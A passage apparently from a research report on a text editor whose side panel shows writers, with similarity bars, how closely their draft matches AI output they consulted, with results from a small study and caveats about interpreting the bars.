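| Sentiment | 0.040 | 0.092 |

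Seeing the suggestion raised all four measures, though the increase in meaning could be due to chance. The effects came mostly from an analytical task in which the AI supplied a complete answer. In a creative task, where it supplied only an outline, only the match in sentiment rose reliably. The type of task and the type of help changed together, so it is unclear which mattered.

The proposed interface is a text editor with a side panel. Writers paste in any AI output they have consulted, and as they type, bars show how similar their draft is to it. Four university students tried it while thinking aloud, with no comparison group. One saw a bar jump when she pasted in AI text, and another tried to push the bars down. A third concluded from the panel that he could rely on the AI more. These reactions show that people can notice the display and respond to it, but its effect on how much they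 take from an AI, and on the quality of their writing, is untested.

The bars would also need careful labelling. People who had never seen the suggestion still scored 0.642 for similarity of meaning, so a writer could easily mistake a bar nearly two-thirds full for a sign that she had copied.

The similarity bars also don't show whether a reviewer agrees with the AI. She may fully agree with a criticism she accepts word for word, and she can lower the bars by rephrasing one she doesn't agree with. The display could still help her remember later which parts of her assessment came from the tool.
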